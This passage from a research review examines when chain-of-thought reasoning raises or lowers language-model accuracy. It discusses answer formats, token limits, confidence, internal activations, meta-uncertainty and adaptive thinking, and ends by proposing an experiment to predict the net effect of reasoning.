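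The answer format could reverse the effect of thinking. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiToM from 55.7% to 48.1% when the questions had multiple-choice options, but raised it from 51.0% to 62.9% when Gong and colleagues removed the options. The researchers read some of the reasoning texts and found that the model had been searching for a justification for each option instead of following the story.

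They also attribute much of the harm to thinking for too long, but the limit on output length may explain some of it. Where the settings allowed it, they limited output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked at that length, so many of these responses may have been cut off before they finished. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking early and forced it to answer, its HiToM accuracy rose to as much as 70.6%, higher than in either ordinary mode.

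### Direct accuracy and confidence

High direct accuracy alone does not reliably predict that reasoning will hurt, because the accuracy at which its gains and losses cancel out differs between datasets. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly does have little to gain. But if Qwen3-4B had repaired and damaged answers on GSM8K at the same rates as on TriviaQA, thinking would have lowered its GSM8K accuracy by about 10 points, whereas it raised it by 7.

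Direct accuracy can fail as a predictor even when the questions stay the same. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple operations with letters, such as counting characters or identifying palindromes. It gave 800 strings to Qwen3.6-27B for the palindrome task, with different numbers of examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Net effect |
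|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 points |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 points |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 points |

Thinking helped with no examples but hurt with one, even though direct accuracy was lower with one. If high direct accuracy caused the harm, thinking should have done better with one example than with none.

The reported figures imply that, with four examples, thinking repaired two answers and damaged 55, for a repair rate of about 5% and a damage rate of about 7%. Almost all the damage came from real palindromes that the model rejected with thinking on, a more one-sided pattern than random changes would produce.

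Thinking did not always do harm when accuracy was already near-perfect, either. For Gemma4-31B, it made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks. Larni and colleagues warn that switching thinking on also changes the prompt template and output length, so they treat the comparison as a test of the switch rather than of the reasoning text alone.

A model's confidence in its direct answer can vary from question to question, so it might be more useful than average accuracy for predicting whether reasoning will help. If a model is right on 90% of the questions where it is 90% confident, reasoning can raise accuracy on those questions by at most 10 points but could lower it by as much as 90. We can therefore use confidence to find the largest possible gain, but we need other evidence to estimate the likely loss.

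Entropy before reasoning has the same limitation. In *Think or Not?*, QwQ-32B's initial confidence helped predict its final accuracy, but this doesn't show that it predicts how much reasoning would change that accuracy. A model can be confident and right both with and without reasoning, so that reasoning has no net effect.

*AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of entropy to train a model that answers questions about documents. The first token of each response selects one of two modes, and the entropy of this choice is highest when both are equally likely. Training first rewards high entropy, so that the model tries both modes, and later low entropy, so that it settles on one. The rewards also depend on which mode gave more correct answers in a group of samples.

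The researchers report that the trained model matches models that always think while using far fewer tokens. This result does not test whether entropy predicts the net effect of thinking. Training directly rewards confident choices, so low entropy after training does not show that the choices are right. Training also steers the model towards not thinking when both modes have similar and reasonably high accuracy, which saves tokens.

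### Internal activations

A model's internal state before it reasons may show whether it already has the answer. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the correct option from this state and compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of always guessing the most common option. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on three benchmarks, along with the effect of the chain-of-thought prompt.

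| Benchmark | Classifier's advantage over guessing | Effect of chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 69 points | −0.3 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedicine) | 22 points | +0.7 points |
| MathQA | 11 points | +44.7 points |

SciQ and MathQA fit the expected pattern: the correct answer was easy to detect in advance on SciQ, where reasoning added nothing, and hard to detect on MathQA, where reasoning helped a great deal. On BioMixQA, the answer was also fairly hard to detect, but reasoning barely helped. An answer may be hard to detect because the model still has something to work out, or because it lacks the knowledge to answer at all. The researchers did not use the classifiers to predict gains, and three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

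Predicting the model's own answer is no more reliable a guide, as the sports and logic questions of Cox and colleagues showed.

*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) went further and used internal activations to choose a prompt, although for writing programs rather than answering questions. Chain of thought raised the pass rate of the base Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B model by 13.4 points but lowered that of the instruction-tuned version by 15.2. In the larger instruction-tuned models, it lowered the rate by 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and raised it by 2.4 at 14 billion.

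Chain of thought hurt the small model largely because responses hit the length limit. It added 112 tokens to the average response, and 7.6 times as many programs were cut off. None of the cut-off programs worked. A measure of false reasoning would not have detected this cause.

The researchers could identify which style of prompt a model had received from the activations in its first few layers, with more than 90% accuracy. This held both for models that chain of thought helped and for models that it hurt, so identifying the style didn't predict its effect. They therefore trained a separate selector for each model to choose among 12 prompt styles, using examples with known results. In seven of eight settings, the selector's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the best single style. It clearly beat chain of thought where chain of thought did the most harm. The selector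 can therefore avoid a bad style, but these results don't show that choosing a style for each problem beats using one good style for all of them, or that a selector trained on one model works on another.

### Uncertainty about the evidence itself

Bogdan (2026) makes the most explicit prediction in *Free Energy Heuristics*, arguing that reasoning hurts when a model cannot determine how reliable its own evidence is, a condition Bogdan calls meta-uncertainty. In the theory, each reasoning step provides information about the world but also commits the model more strongly to an estimate of its own reliability, which carries a penalty. When meta-uncertainty is high enough, the penalty eventually exceeds the benefit of the added information, and the model should stop after a few steps.

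Bogdan proposes to estimate meta-uncertainty from three signs: how much the answer changes when the question is reworded, how much it varies between samples, and how far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. In a simulation where meta-uncertainty was known, the first two had rank correlations with it of 1.00 and 0.96, but the third had a correlation of only 0.04.

The main experiment's prediction was registered before any data were collected. The experiment compared questions designed to have high meta-uncertainty, such as long-range forecasts and ethical dilemmas, with control questions that had definite answers. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from no reasoning to about 15 steps or reasoning of no set length. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 7,875 responses. The experiment would count as a success only if the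 results showed with more than 95% probability that reasoning helped less on the uncertain questions, and if accuracy on those questions fell by more than 6 points.

Both conditions were met. The estimated fall was 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), and the control questions showed no such fall. The effect was clear in the capable medium-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

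This prediction was made in advance, but it tests only part of the theory. The main comparison pooled all amounts of reasoning, including three short steps, and compared them with no reasoning, so it doesn't test whether a few steps help before further steps start to hurt. It also sorted the questions by category instead of by measured meta-uncertainty. The control questions included simple multiplication, so the two groups of questions differed in subject and difficulty as well as in uncertainty.

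Accuracy on the uncertain questions is also hard to interpret. Bogdan chose them because they have no objective answer, but the benchmark marks multiple-choice responses against a designated one. Some questions ask about events in 2030 or later, so the designated answer cannot be based on the actual outcome. Reasoning may have moved models away from the designated answers without making their judgement worse. A better test would use questions that experts find uncertain now but that will have known answers within months.

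### Letting the model choose whether to think

Letting a model choose whether to reason before answering each question tests in practice whether it can predict when reasoning will help. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, trained models to make this choice on mathematics problems. The models first learned from examples with and without reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for those given without reasoning, and was adjusted so that long responses did not have too little influence on training.

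The table shows average results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, compared with thinking every time. RouteLLM uses a separate program to choose the mode, while AdaptThink and Thinkless are earlier ways of training the model to choose.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never think | −31.6 points | −70.1% |
| RouteLLM | −6.8 points | −24.4% |
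| Thinkless | −0.5 points | −41.6% |
| AdaptThink | 0.0 points | −39.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | +3.6 points | −43.9% |

The first four methods saved tokens without improving accuracy. The last also improved accuracy, but choosing when to think can hardly explain the gain. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, although the model skipped thinking on only 9.6% of problems. Skipping alone could produce that gain only if direct answers to those problems were 55 points more accurate than answers with thinking. The extra training probably improved the answers. Training a model in the same way with thinking always on would show how much the choice added.

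The model also saved tokens in different ways on different benchmarks. On MATH-500, it skipped thinking on 77.6% of problems. If that share of responses had the usual length without thinking and the rest had the usual length with thinking, the average would fall from 8,309 tokens to about 3,330, close to the actual 3,403. On the 2024 AIME, the same calculation gives a saving of only 8%, but the actual saving was 41%, so most of it must have come from shorter reasoning.

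The model skipped thinking far more often on MATH-500 than on the AIME, which shows that it can recognise difficulty. Recognising easy problems is enough to save tokens, but to raise accuracy the model also has to recognise problems on which thinking would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The MARGO experiments tested this more directly on factual questions, and the best method of choosing when to think did only slightly better than always thinking.

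### An experiment that would measure both terms

None of these studies measured gain and noise separately and used them to predict the net effect on new datasets. Bogdan made a prediction in advance but measured neither gain nor noise. Gekhman and colleagues measured the effects of recalled facts, false facts and filler, but did not use those measurements to predict how thinking would affect results on other tests.

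To test this, researchers could first estimate how much each kind of content matters on a few datasets. A checker would label the statements in each reasoning text as true and relevant, false, or neither, without seeing the final answer or knowing whether it was right. It would leave out any statement that gave the answer. The researchers would then remove true statements and correct false ones, a few at a time, and have the model answer again. They would also replace the whole text with filler to estimate how much the extra computation helps.

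For a new dataset, the researchers would read a small sample of reasoning texts and calculate

predicted net effect = ug − fh + c.

Here u and f are the average numbers of useful and false statements per text. The average benefit of a useful statement is g, the average harm of a false one is h, and c is the effect of filler, all measured on the earlier datasets. If u is 4, g is 2 points, h is 5 points and c is 1 point, the prediction is a gain of 4 points with one false statement per text and a loss of 1 point with two. The researchers would publish the prediction before comparing the model's accuracy with and without thinking on the remaining questions.

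The formula assumes that the effects add up, which may be wrong. One false step can make ten true ones useless, and the experiments in The Curse of CoT suggest that the position of the text matters too. The researchers could also register a more complicated formula, if they fixed both before seeing the results.

The experiment would need many questions. Thinking changed whether Qwen3-8B answered correctly on about 19% of TriviaQA questions. At that rate, comparing one answer with thinking and one without on each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the net effect, which is too large to distinguish a small gain from a small loss. Sampling several answers per question in each mode would reduce this error and help distinguish consistent harm from chance. Every response would also need a token limit high enough for it to finish.

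The most informative datasets would be ones where simple rules make different predictions from the formula or from one another. Judging by task type, thinking should help on symbolic puzzles with hidden rules and have little effect on single-fact questions, but most existing results show the opposite. Other good tests would present the same palindromes with and without examples, or the same HiToM stories with and without answer options. Task type stays the same within each pair, so it cannot predict a change in the effect of thinking. The formula could predict one if the reasoning texts contained different numbers of useful and false statements. The formula should also be tested on models that were not used to estimate g, h and c, since those values may hold for only one model.
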